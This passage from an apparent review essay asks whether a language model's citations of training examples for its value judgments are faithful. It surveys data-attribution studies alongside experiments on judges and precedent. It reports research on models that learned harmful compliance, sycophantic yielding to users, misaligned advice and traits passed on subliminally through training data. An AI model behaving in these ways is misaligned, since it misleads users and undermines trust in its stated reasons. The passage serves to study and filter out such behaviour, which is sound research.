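Paulo and colleagues then tried to find what made a conversation influential. They had a language model rate each one for wrongness, potential for harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. Only wrongness and overconfidence correlated with influence, and only moderately. Selecting training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did, and conversation length predicted very little. In one of the ten most influential conversations, the assistant tells a would-be copywriter to write anything and rely on a spellchecker. In another, it tells someone returning to work to claim they were undercover for an intelligence agency. In one of the ten least influential, it recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. The first two examples are more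 blatant, but blatancy did not account for the ranking as a whole, and the researchers say they have no convincing explanation.

Their results therefore support the dependence condition for large groups of conversations but do not settle whether the feature condition holds. An assistant in this position could name influential conversations without being able to say which of their features mattered, and the explanation "because the partner has not consented" requires identifying such a feature.

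### When filtering fails

The bad-advice conversations all resemble one another, and the model learned something new from them. Developers' ordinary fine-tuning data is much more varied, and retraining tests on it have given conflicting results.

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced an unintended fault in the model OLMo 2 7B. Preference training on 378,000 pairs of answers, each with one preferred and one rejected, had taught the model to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It still refused the same requests without one. Xiao and Aranguri recorded how the model's internal activity differed between complying and refusing, then looked for training pairs in which the preferred answer differed from the rejected one in the same way. In many of the closest matches, the preferred answer complied with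 a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Keeping those pairs but swapping which answer was preferred reduced it by 78%, but also slightly reduced mathematical ability. Reversal also had more effect than deletion in the toy model. Xiao and Aranguri got the largest reduction, 84%, by removing everything written by four of the 20 language models that generated the data. At 30,000 pairs, their method beat both a gradient-based ranking and a language model's ratings of toxicity, but both of those did better when the fewest pairs were removed. The best method for finding thousands of bad pairs may therefore not be the best for choosing a few to cite.

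Rosser and Lee report a result much less favourable to citations in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned an intermediate version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples from its developers' own data, and chose seven behaviours that became more common. Several involved values, such as leaning liberal on political questions, invoking ethical frameworks, giving both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with several attribution methods, removed the top 10% and retrained. Except for refusing harmful requests, this generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing 10% at random. They could reduce refusals by removing the right examples. A model trained only on coding problems did not learn to refuse, but it did when they added the examples ranked highest for refusal.

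The failure is surprising because some of the behaviours seemed easy to trace. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", so removing 10% of the examples should have been more than enough to eliminate them, yet the model used such phrases as often as before. Removing bold type from the training data didn't make the model use it less. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced most of the behaviours to some degree, including the liberal lean.

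Rosser and Lee tested their methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, where they knew which half caused the misalignment. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language model judged most responsible reduced this to zero, and removing those picked by a classifier working from the model's internal activity reduced it to 2.7%. So those two methods can find the cause when there is a clear one. EK-FAC did only slightly better than random removal (12.2% against 13.9%), so its failure on the broader behaviours is weaker evidence than the failures of the other two methods.

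Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. The fine-tuning data may have taught these behaviours so diffusely that no tenth of it was responsible, or the model may have acquired them before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant-like character that almost any conversational training would bring out. They favour the second, partly because the model had seen a lot of assistant-style text by then. Their experiment used a small sample of the full dataset and a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, so the results may not apply to a developer's complete training run.

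Either explanation would count against the citation of the diary. If respect for other people's privacy is part of a general assistant character, the three cited conversations could have the highest scores in the fine-tuning data and still fail the dependence condition.

### Wikipedia edits about animal welfare

A volunteer group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians adds sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles about restaurants, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) asked whether these edits affect language models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 of the edits mixed with 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, in five runs that each used a different order. Then they used MAGIC to rank all 236 texts by their influence on 80 queries about animal welfare, such as one about a supermarket and cage-free eggs.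 In all five runs, the ten most influential texts were all edits by the group. For 90 other queries about the same organisations and people, only four to six of the top ten were the group's edits, about as many as chance would produce.

The group of edits therefore ranked first in every run, but the individual edits in the top ten changed from run to run. The most consistent one that Brazilek and colleagues report, about a restaurant company's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens, made the top ten in four of the five runs. MAGIC is the most accurate method available for this kind of fine-tuning, so the changes probably reflect real differences between the runs and not just errors in the scores.

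They also trained one model on the edits alone and another on the unrelated passages. The model trained on the edits was better at predicting animal-welfare text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 8.4, against 12.4 for the other model. This confirms that the edits had an effect, but training on any text about animal welfare would probably have helped too. The researchers acknowledge that they would need a comparison with animal-welfare text by other people to isolate the effect of the group's own framing.

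Their title refers to values, which perplexity doesn't measure. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a later study of writing on animal welfare, objects that the measure conflates what a model has seen with the position it takes. A model can get better at predicting a paragraph about caged hens without becoming more likely to tell a user that caging them is wrong. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what a chatbot tells people. They also have a stake in the result, since they are affiliated with animal-welfare organisations, and Gnauck belongs to the group that made the edits.

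Their claim that the edits have already shaped the largest commercial models is much weaker. They estimate that the effect on those models would be only two to five times smaller than in their experiment. But this estimate compares the amounts of text used to pretrain small and large models. The experiment instead measured the effect of fine-tuning on a set in which half the texts were the group's edits, and 118 edits would be a tiny fraction of pretraining data.

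### From a fifth of the data to three conversations

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, came closer to testing whether a short list of cited examples matters. They trained a small model on literary texts, had it write a few sentences, and ranked the training passages by their influence on each. Then they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages, between 0.1% and 0.6% of the data, and retrained. The new models were worse at predicting the sentences, and the decline was larger than when rival methods chose the passages. A few dozen texts can therefore measurably affect a particular output, at least in a very small model. But the test covered only four sentences, none of them a value judgment, and the researchers observe that influence on style tends to be spread over many passages.

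Judging by figures from Paulo and colleagues, three conversations might have very little effect. Removing about 1,180 of the most influential conversations lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points, or about 0.004 points per conversation, so three average members of that group would account for 0.013 points. Each run produced 440 answers, so a single changed answer shifts the rate by 0.23 points. Even if the top three were ten times as influential as the average, removing them would change only about half an answer on average. This assumes that effects add up, and a few conversations might matter far more than that, but the experiment could not have detected it.

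Engineers could directly test whether the cited examples mattered if the assistant's fine-tuning is practical to repeat. They would retrain it with the same seed but without the diary, the letters and the email, then compare the probability of "wrong" before and after. They would also need to repeat this with other sets of three, including random ones and privacy conversations the assistant did not cite, to find out whether removing the cited cases had a larger effect. None of these studies ran this test on a value judgment.

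MAGIC is accurate enough that such a test could plausibly succeed for a small fine-tuned model, showing that the three cited conversations raised the probability of the verdict slightly more than most others did. That would be enough to say that they contributed to the verdict, but not that the verdict came from them, unless it also disappeared without them. A developer could more easily establish a claim about a whole class of data, for example that the assistant is less likely to approve of reading a partner's messages because its training included several thousand conversations about consent. Engineers could remove all of those conversations, retrain the model, and see what it says about the phone.

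## Matched-text experiments on which features matter

Suppose engineers removed every conversation about consent, retrained the assistant, and found that it now approved of reading the partner's messages. They still wouldn't know whether it had learned about consent from those conversations, because the conversations may also have shared stern endings, worried users and questions beginning "would it be wrong". An influence score has the same limitation because it estimates the combined effect of all a text's features. Paulo and colleagues could rank the conversations in their bad-advice data by influence, but they couldn't explain what made the top ones influential.

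A very small model shows how completely a score can hide the operative feature. Let its score for "wrong" be

$$s = a\,c + b\,w$$

where $c$ is how strongly the model registers that somebody has not consented, $w$ is how strongly it registers the phrase "would it be wrong", and $a$ and $b$ are its weights. Both weights start at zero. The model then takes one training step of size 0.05 on the diary conversation, towards a score of 1. With the squared loss used earlier, this sets $a = 0.05c$ and $b = 0.05w$. The question about the phone has the same two features as the diary. The last column gives the score for a twin of that question, in which the partner has asked the user to read the messages aloud, so that $c = 0$.

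| Model | $c$ | $w$ | Phone question | Twin with consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers the wording more strongly | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Registers the lack of consent more strongly | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Removing the diary would lower the phone score by 0.50 in both models, so the diary gets the same influence score in each. But 0.45 of that drop comes from the wording in one model and from consent in the other, which only the twin question shows.

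Breaking the score down by word would not solve this. A text's loss is an average over its tokens, so its influence divides exactly into a share for each token. But a large share for the "no" at the end of the diary conversation would not show whether the model learned to predict it from the daughter's lack of consent or from the way the mother phrased her question. It helps to compare a matched pair, two texts that differ in only one feature. Researchers can vary either the output they are trying to explain or the training text, depending on which question they want to answer.

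### Varying the output

Sindlinger and colleagues varied the output, using grammar because changing a single word can make a correct sentence incorrect, as when "The boy hurt himself" becomes "The boy hurt herself." For a given grammatical pattern, they trained one model on the full training data and another on the same data without the sentences their filters identified as containing the pattern. They kept only the test pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which is good evidence that the removed sentences had taught the pattern. They then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences.

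Their main score is the influence contrast. For a training sentence $z$, a correct test sentence $s^+$ and its altered twin $s^-$,

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, s^+) - \mathcal{I}(z, s^-)$$

Any effect that $z$ has equally on both sentences cancels out. A training sentence about boys getting hurt would help the model predict either twin, so its contrast should be near zero unless it also affects the choice between "himself" and "herself".

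For each test pair, the analysis covered the ten training sentences with the highest contrast. With the best attribution method, up to 86% of these sentences contained the target pattern when that pattern was "there" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars". The figure was at most 51% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, at most 35% of the top sentences mentioned both relevant names.

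Most of the sentences cited for a reflexive seemed wrong at face value, but many of them were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, yet it could help teach a model that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. An ordinary word search using the same contrast found reflexives in all of its top ten results because the matched texts differed only in that word. Those results would make tidier citations, but they don't show what the model learned from.

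Facts were harder to trace to particular sentences. Removing the sentences that mentioned both names, and some that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, so the model could usually get the same answers from other text. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences contained only one of the two names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably ranked high because the method scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text.

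In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether sentences without the target pattern matter. They ranked 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical patterns, again using the difference between a correct sentence and its twin. Sentences that directly contained the pattern made up at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential, and less than 19% for 14 of the 15 patterns. The researchers then set the direct examples aside, removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, and retrained.

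Removing a pattern's indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for every pattern and for all five sets of starting weights. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, removing the indirect evidence also lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of direct examples. The effect was mainly limited to the pattern itself, since removing one pattern's indirect evidence lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

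These sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than the random ones did, but they shared more grammatical structure. In one test of reflexives, the model had to match the pronoun to "patients" instead of the nearer word "couch" inside a relative clause. An influential sentence for this pattern, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," has a reflexive and a plural subject but no relative clause.

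If value judgments work similarly, the diary conversation may matter less to the verdict about the phone than conversations that contain only part of the reason, such as one about borrowing a neighbour's ladder without asking. A faithful citation would then have to name some cases that seem irrelevant. However, this kind of work is easier with grammar, because linguists can say which structures a sentence shares with a pattern, while there is no agreed list of the parts of "the partner has not consented".

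The influence contrast also depends on having the right twin. For reflexives and one other pattern, Sindlinger and colleagues found that scores based on the correct sentence alone did not work. For the phone, contrasting "It would be wrong" with an obvious twin, "It would be fine", would find training cases that favour the verdict for any reason. Engineers interested in consent should instead attribute the difference between the assistant's answers when the partner has consented and when they have not. Even this would show only that the diary made the assistant more sensitive to consent, not which part of the diary did so.

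### Varying the training text

To learn which features matter, researchers have to change the training text. *Assert, don't describe*, by Jasmine Brazilek and Harper Dunn, does this for writing about animal welfare. They assembled 1,000 pairs of short passages, 100 pairs for each of ten features. In one pair about an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, the first passage says sensors have "conclusively confirmed" that it is there, and the second says preliminary data suggests that it may be. For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages with the feature and another copy on the 100 without it. They repeated this with five random seeds for each of two models, making 200 fine-tunes in total.

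The experiment tested each model on 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. One answer favours animal welfare, and the other acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion. The two use almost the same welfare vocabulary, so a model cannot favour one merely because training made words like "suffering" more probable. The preference score is the average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare answer minus that of the other.

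The effect of a feature is the difference in this score between the models trained with it and without it. Certainty had the largest effect on Llama 3.2 1B, at +0.192. The probability per token of the pro-welfare answer, relative to the other answer, was therefore about 21% higher after training on the confident passages, since $e^{0.192} \approx 1.21$. The table lists all ten effects, along with a judgment, not taken from the study, about whether each feature could be a reason for a verdict on animal welfare.

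| Feature present | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B | Could it be a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 | Yes |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 | Partly |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) | Partly |
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) | Only as evidence |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 | Only as evidence |
| Evaluative language | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) | No, it states a verdict |
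| Present instead of past | +0.069 | +0.069 | Rarely |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 | No |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 | No |
| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | Not significant | No |

The replication on Mistral, a model about seven times larger, was weaker. Nine of the ten effects had the same direction as on Llama, but only six were statistically significant, and the five largest effects on Llama all shrank. Certainty and hedging are nearly opposites, so their effects should be about equal in size. On Llama they roughly were, but on Mistral the effect of hedging was seven times that of certainty. The five seeds varied only the training, not the passages, so a significant result does not show that another 100 pairs would give the same effect.

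Both models already favoured animal welfare before any fine-tuning, choosing the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Most of the Llama fine-tunes lowered the preference score, which fell from 0.774 to 0.688 after training on the confident passages and to 0.496 after training on the tentative ones. The +0.192 for certainty therefore means that confident passages weakened the model's preference for animal welfare less than tentative ones did. Training on passages with moral vocabulary raised the score above its starting point, to 0.891.

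Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model adopts a position from text that asserts it, but learns only the scene from text that describes one. They advise animal welfare writers to use words such as "cruelty" and to avoid hedging. Brazilek did the research at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and also co-wrote the study of Wikipedia edits, so the advice serves a cause that the research was meant to help. An independent replication would therefore be useful, although the passages, test questions and code are public, and the paper reports the results that make its advice look weaker.

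The researchers first tried to measure these effects by scoring individual passages with MAGIC, which had accurately predicted the results of retraining in other tests. It failed here: as the dataset grew from 100 pairs to 1,000, the estimated effects shrank towards zero, and the largest estimates changed sign between versions. Paired passages that differ in one feature have almost the same gradients, so random variation from the order of training can easily exceed the difference between them. The table therefore reports effects for groups of 100 passages. If an assistant attributes a value judgment to one feature of one training conversation, it is making a claim that MAGIC could not support even with pairs written for that purpose.

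### Which of the ten features could be reasons

Of the ten features, severe harm has the best claim to being morally relevant. In the sample pair, the trapped animal is bleeding from deep cuts in one version and resting without signs of distress in the other, and on most moral views that difference matters to how people ought to treat the animal. Severe harm also had the largest effect on Mistral. Narrative structure, sensory detail and first-person narration are incidental, since telling an act as a story does not make it worse.

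The effect of moral vocabulary is harder to classify because the paired passages differ in more than vocabulary. One passage says that there is a moral duty to free trapped animals and that neglecting them is a form of cruelty. The other says that there is a protocol for freeing them because a trapped animal increases the risk of obstruction and contamination. The first reason concerns the treatment of the animal, and the second concerns the state of the building. The experiment can't distinguish an effect of this difference in reasons from an effect of words like "cruelty" that would be just as strong in a passage about something else. The passages with moral vocabulary also contained more words about animal welfare in general, and matching the vocabulary of the test answers does not remove that difference between the training texts.

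Emotion words have a similar problem. "Trembling" and "frightened" describe the animal's condition, and its fear is a reason to help it. The twin replaces them with "motionless", which changes the condition as well as the tone. A stricter pair would keep the fear and vary only the tone.

The effect of certainty on these answers probably came from the confident manner of the writing. A rescuer has more reason to open a shaft if sensors have confirmed that an animal is inside, but that confirmation is no reason to think anything about fishing, laboratory research or the other matters the test asked about. The effect of hedging probably came from its manner too. This matters for the authority condition, because these results suggest that a passage that argues carefully and admits its doubts has less effect on the model than one that simply asserts, even though it may deserve more weight.

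Evaluative language, such as calling a rescuer's conduct "admirable", expresses a judgment without giving a reason for it. An assistant that learned from such a passage would be repeating someone's judgment, like a court that cites the outcome of an earlier case but leaves out the reasoning. When something happened usually matters little, since an animal that suffered years ago suffered just as much, though it can affect what anyone should do now.

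On Llama, several features that give no reason for a judgment had effects about as large as features that might give one. Narrative structure moved the preference score more than severe harm did. If the same is true of conversations about privacy, when the assistant explains that the partner has not consented, it could be citing a real feature of the diary that had less effect than how the story was told.

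### Training texts that offer no reason

In these experiments, a reader could see the feature that had an effect. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that this is not always possible, because of an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats, although no training example mentions an animal.

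According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues partly explained the effect by tracing it to "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly prevents the effect. Researchers can therefore identify quite precisely what in the data produced the student's preference, but the answer is a list of digits. Citing those digits could meet the dependence condition and name the operative feature correctly, but it would still give the user nothing to consider.

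However, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. It also largely depended on using the same opening instructions in training and testing. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals when the instructions matched, but in 12.9% when the test had no instructions, not far above the 8.9% measured before fine-tuning. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student are copies of the same model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that it can transfer between different models when the training questions cover a broad enough range of subjects.

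It is also uncertain whether the student acquires a value. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that in studies of preferences the teacher always likes the target, such as cats, so the student may have picked up only the topic and not the teacher's liking for it. Liking an animal is also very different from making a moral judgment.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found something similar in data that developers actually use. They studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then gives a wrong answer because the user objects. OLMo 3 7B did this 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

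In about half of the training pairs, a large model had written every preferred answer and a much smaller one every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to users. After training on that half alone, the trained model gave in 35% of the time. Training on the same pairs with the labels swapped, so that the small model's answers were preferred, lowered the rate to 0.6%. The texts were identical and only the direction of preference changed, so this is a matched comparison of whole datasets.

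The pairs don't appear to favour giving in to the user. Only 11 of about 260,000 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the behaviour. Another model graded every pair and found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues also removed up to 60,000 of the pairs ranked highest by the method that Xiao and Aranguri had successfully used to trace compliance with harmful requests, but this did not reduce sycophancy. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so no particular pair was needed.

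The swap reversed every difference between the two models, so it does not isolate the effect of sycophancy. The researchers therefore trained students on 15 pairings of models and found that the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate fairly well ($R^2 = 0.76$). Larger models also tend to be more sycophantic, so the difference in size may explain part of this relationship. The experiment measured agreement on factual questions, not moral ones.

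Still, the user might insist that the partner wouldn't mind, and the assistant might then change its mind about the messages. If it learned to yield in this way, no conversation should be cited to explain the change. An accurate explanation would have to say which models wrote the preferred and rejected answers, which would be worth knowing as a reason to distrust the new verdict.

### Attributing to a concept

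Matched pairs take a lot of work, and a developer could not write and test a set for every answer. Kowal and colleagues offer a partial remedy with Concept Influence, their version of the influence formula, which explains how active a chosen concept is inside the model while it processes an answer. If $a_\ell(x; \theta)$ is the list of numbers that represents text $x$ at layer $\ell$ of the network, and $v$ is a direction that stands for the concept, the behaviour to explain becomes

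$$\varphi_v(\theta) = v^\top a_\ell(x; \theta)$$

With a direction for "lack of consent", the method would rank training conversations by how much each one made the model represent a lack of consent when it dealt with the phone.

The researchers tested the method on four sets of fine-tuning data, covering opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half the examples in each set were harmless and half were bad, such as dangerous advice or insecure code. The researchers ranked the examples using a direction associated with an "evil" persona, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model. On all four sets, this reduced the evil behaviour of Qwen2.5-7B more than ranking the examples with ordinary influence functions did.

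For example, a model trained on the bad opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon from the black market, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. Ordinary influence functions identified groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence identified groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. The ordinary scores reflected the incidental content of the answer, much as a search on the phone question might return conversations about phones.

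Results were less clear on a real collection of assistant conversations, where Kowal and colleagues tried to keep the safest data while preserving the model's ability to follow instructions. When they kept very little of the data, Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions, though within the margin of error. It did better when they kept more than a tenth. Vector Filter, a much simpler method that measures how strongly each training text activates the chosen direction, did better than both and was about 20 times faster. A model trained on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter selected matched the ability of one trained on everything (67 on a standard test) and had a lower evil score (0.8 against 2.3).

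Vector Filter is useful for cleaning training data but is a poor basis for a citation. It measures whether a text contains the concept, not whether training on that text had any effect, so its results can indicate what a case is about but don't test the dependence condition. On the mathematics data, where the bad examples were wrong sums with nothing visibly evil in them, it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

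Concept Influence also needs a direction that represents the concept it is labeled with. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, give good reason for caution. They searched 14 models for components that affect how a sentence such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" continues. They then wrote matched pairs of phrases that differed in a moral standard, in another standard such as manners or prudence, or only in a neutral detail, and showed them to the models with and without the word "morally". Five people who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs, and 227 passed.

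The features that had seemed to represent morality responded mostly to the word "morally" and much less to what the phrase was about. Attention heads are parts of the network that bring in information from earlier words, and the heads that changed a moral answer mattered just as much in judgments about rudeness or carelessness. The models did represent which standard applied. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction that carried this information weakened the preference for the morally better phrase by 2% to 11%. So a suitable direction may exist, but a feature's label is weak evidence that engineers have found it.

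A direction meant to represent "lack of consent" could likewise represent the word "consent" or bad behaviour in general. Engineers could test it on matched pairs before using it. It should respond to a story in which a friend takes a bicycle without asking, however the story is worded, but not to a story about routine surgery that mentions a consent form.

### Does choosing the concept assume the answer?

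Concept Influence returns a ranked list of training conversations for any concept engineers choose. If they choose "lack of consent" because the assistant gave that as its reason, the diary may well be near the top. With a direction for "privacy", the diary might rank just as high, and so might a conversation about locked drawers. The list shows which texts most affected the chosen concept, but not that the concept affected the verdict.

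Lawyers face the same difficulty when they decide how generally to describe a precedent. Someone who has already decided that *Donoghue* is about dangerous products will find that it supports a rule about dangerous products, although the court's reasoning and later cases limit which descriptions are available.

Engineers can get a similar check by comparing several concepts chosen in advance. They could rank the conversations separately by consent, privacy and loss of trust, remove the top thousand from one ranking at a time, retrain each time, and see which removal most weakens the verdict about the phone. They could also suppress each concept inside the model and see whether the verdict changes. Either test could count against consent, so including it as a candidate would not assume the answer. But the comparison can only find the best of the concepts the engineers included. If the verdict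 came from the phrase "would it be wrong", and nobody had listed wording as a candidate, consent might still rank first.

Kowal and colleagues tested one way to avoid relying on such a list. They trained a very small model to write hostile text in response to a trigger, then compared its internal features before and after training. This identified the new features without using any knowledge of the trigger, and attributing to those features recovered the responsible training examples with high accuracy. The result is encouraging, although the behaviour was blatant and entirely new to the model. A disposition to respect privacy that developed gradually across many kinds of text would be much harder to pick out.

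A training example may also have no level of generality of its own. Researchers at Anthropic trained two models on different documents, one set attributing cheese preferences to the value of affordability and the other to pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both models on the same examples of cheese preferences, and each generalised towards the value in the documents it had been trained on earlier. Citing one of those examples, with affordability as the reason, could therefore be correct for one model and false for the other. A legal precedent's meaning also depends on the surrounding law, which lawyers can read, but the background that gives a training example its meaning may be spread across everything the model learned earlier.

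### Matched pairs and the binding reason

A matched pair resembles Wambaugh's inversion test, except that engineers can retrain the model on the changed text instead of imagining the result. They can also vary one feature at a time, while courts must wait for someone to bring a suitable case, which will usually differ from the earlier one in several ways. The product, the defect, the seal and the buyer all changed between *Donoghue* and *Grant*.

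But a matched pair identifies whatever had an effect, while lawyers look for the part of the reasoning that was meant to justify the decision. If later courts learned that a judge had ruled for a claimant partly because of her good manners, they would not treat good manners as part of the binding reason. Lawyers can ignore such influences because the judgment has authority as a public statement of reasons, whatever moved the judge in private. A training example has no comparable authority, so a case-provenance explanation has to show that the feature that had the effect is also the one that gives a reason.

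Changing a single feature is also harder when that feature is a reason. Suppose engineers rewrite the diary conversation so that the daughter has agreed to her mother reading it. If they keep the answer "don't read it", the new conversation gives bad advice, and if they change the answer, the twins differ in two ways. They can avoid this by changing only the reason in the answer and keeping the facts and the verdict the same. One version would say that the daughter has not consented, and its twin would say that reading the diary would damage her trust in her mother.

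Engineers could write several hundred such pairs, matched in length and tone, train one copy of the assistant on each version, and ask both copies about cases where the reasons lead to different verdicts. For example, the partner might have agreed to let the user read the messages but be likely to feel hurt afterwards. If the copy trained on the consent versions is more willing to approve, the stated reason has had an effect separate from that of the verdict and the style. That would be direct evidence on the feature condition for conversations of this kind. The effect of the diary example alone would probably be too small to measure, as it was for single passages about animals.

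## Experiments on the reasons judges and models state

A matched pair lets engineers compare the feature that changed a model's output with the feature its explanation cites. Researchers have run a similar check on judges. A judge who cites a precedent to explain a ruling makes a claim much like the assistant's claim about the diary. Researchers can test the judge's claim by giving comparable judges the same case with different precedents and seeing whether their rulings differ.

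### An appeal from a war crimes tribunal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, ran this test on US federal judges. Each judge had 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The researchers wrote briefs that focused on one easily understood question of law. They varied whether the precedent supported or went against the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic or unsympathetic, and showed each judge one of the four resulting versions.

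Law professors who answered a survey predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character, which was legally irrelevant. They were wrong.

| What varied | Effect on the rate of affirming | Judges' written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | None detectable | Discussed it |
| Defendant's characteristics | 45 percentage points | Never mentioned them |

If an AI system had produced these results, most researchers would call its explanations unfaithful, because the precedent it cited had no visible effect on its decisions and its stated reasons omitted the feature that did affect them. Each judge saw only one defendant and had no way of knowing how they would have ruled on the other, so the judges were not necessarily hiding anything.

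"No detectable effect" is weaker than it sounds, however. Spamann and Klöhn had 32 judges, so about 16 saw each precedent. If roughly half of each group affirmed, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{16} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{16}} \approx 0.18$$

A 95% confidence interval would then reach about 35 points in either direction, so the experiment would probably have failed to detect the effect of a precedent that changed the vote of one judge in four. The effect of the defendant's characteristics, equivalent to about seven judges in 16, was large enough to detect ($p < 0.01$), but small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate its size.

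The precedent was also deliberately weak, so a judge who gave it little weight may have been applying the law correctly. In that case, the odd result is how much attention judges gave it in their written reasons.

### More judges and a different case

Spamann and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment, which addresses the problem of sample size. In *Judges in the Lab*, 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States decided an international criminal appeal and set the prison sentence. A computer randomly gave each judge one of three precedents (against the defendant, in the defendant's favour, or strongly in the defendant's favour) and a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant. It also assigned a short, medium or long sentence as an anchor, a number that may pull a person's own estimate towards it.

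The precedent had a barely detectable effect. The researchers estimated that it was smaller than the effects of the defendant's characteristics and the anchor, and they could rule out that it was much larger. The judges' written reasons differed between countries but not between common-law and civil-law systems, which is surprising if common-law judges treat precedent as a special kind of authority.

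But the precedent was horizontal, meaning it came from a court at the same level. Such rulings usually bind less strictly than a higher court's, and a judge risks less by not following one. The experiment doesn't show how the same judges would treat a clear ruling from their own supreme court.

Not every experiment has found that sympathy influences judges, either. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. They varied what the law required, whether it was a rule (like a speed limit) or a standard (like reasonable care), and which party deserved sympathy. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. The difference may be that people have stronger feelings about an accused war criminal than about a driver.

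If neither the law nor sympathy explains much, something else must explain why the judges disagreed. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, warn against guessing what it is. Showing that an irrelevant fact affects judges does not show that the law has no effect, because either could account for the large remainder that is still unexplained. They report that few experiments have directly tested the law's effect on judges, and that those few find it "puzzlingly weak".

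In realistic experiments, judges regularly cite precedents whose effect on the result researchers can barely detect. This isn't enough to conclude that judges' citations are a façade, but on this evidence they would not pass the dependence condition. A stronger precedent might well do better.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 elite American law students on the war crimes appeal. The students' decisions followed the law rather than sympathy, while the judges' decisions did the reverse. The two groups also consulted the documents in different patterns and gave different written reasons. A student who cited the precedent was more likely than a judge to be citing something that had affected the decision. This does not make the students better judges, since they may have treated the case as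 an exam in which they were obviously expected to discuss the precedent.

*A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) tested how Wikipedia articles written by law students about decided cases affected real courts. The articles led judges to cite those cases more often and influenced the wording of their opinions. A judge may have found a case on Wikipedia, then read the case itself and properly relied on it. But a reader who sees only the citation would not guess that an anonymous student's article was part of the reason for it.

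### Language models as judges

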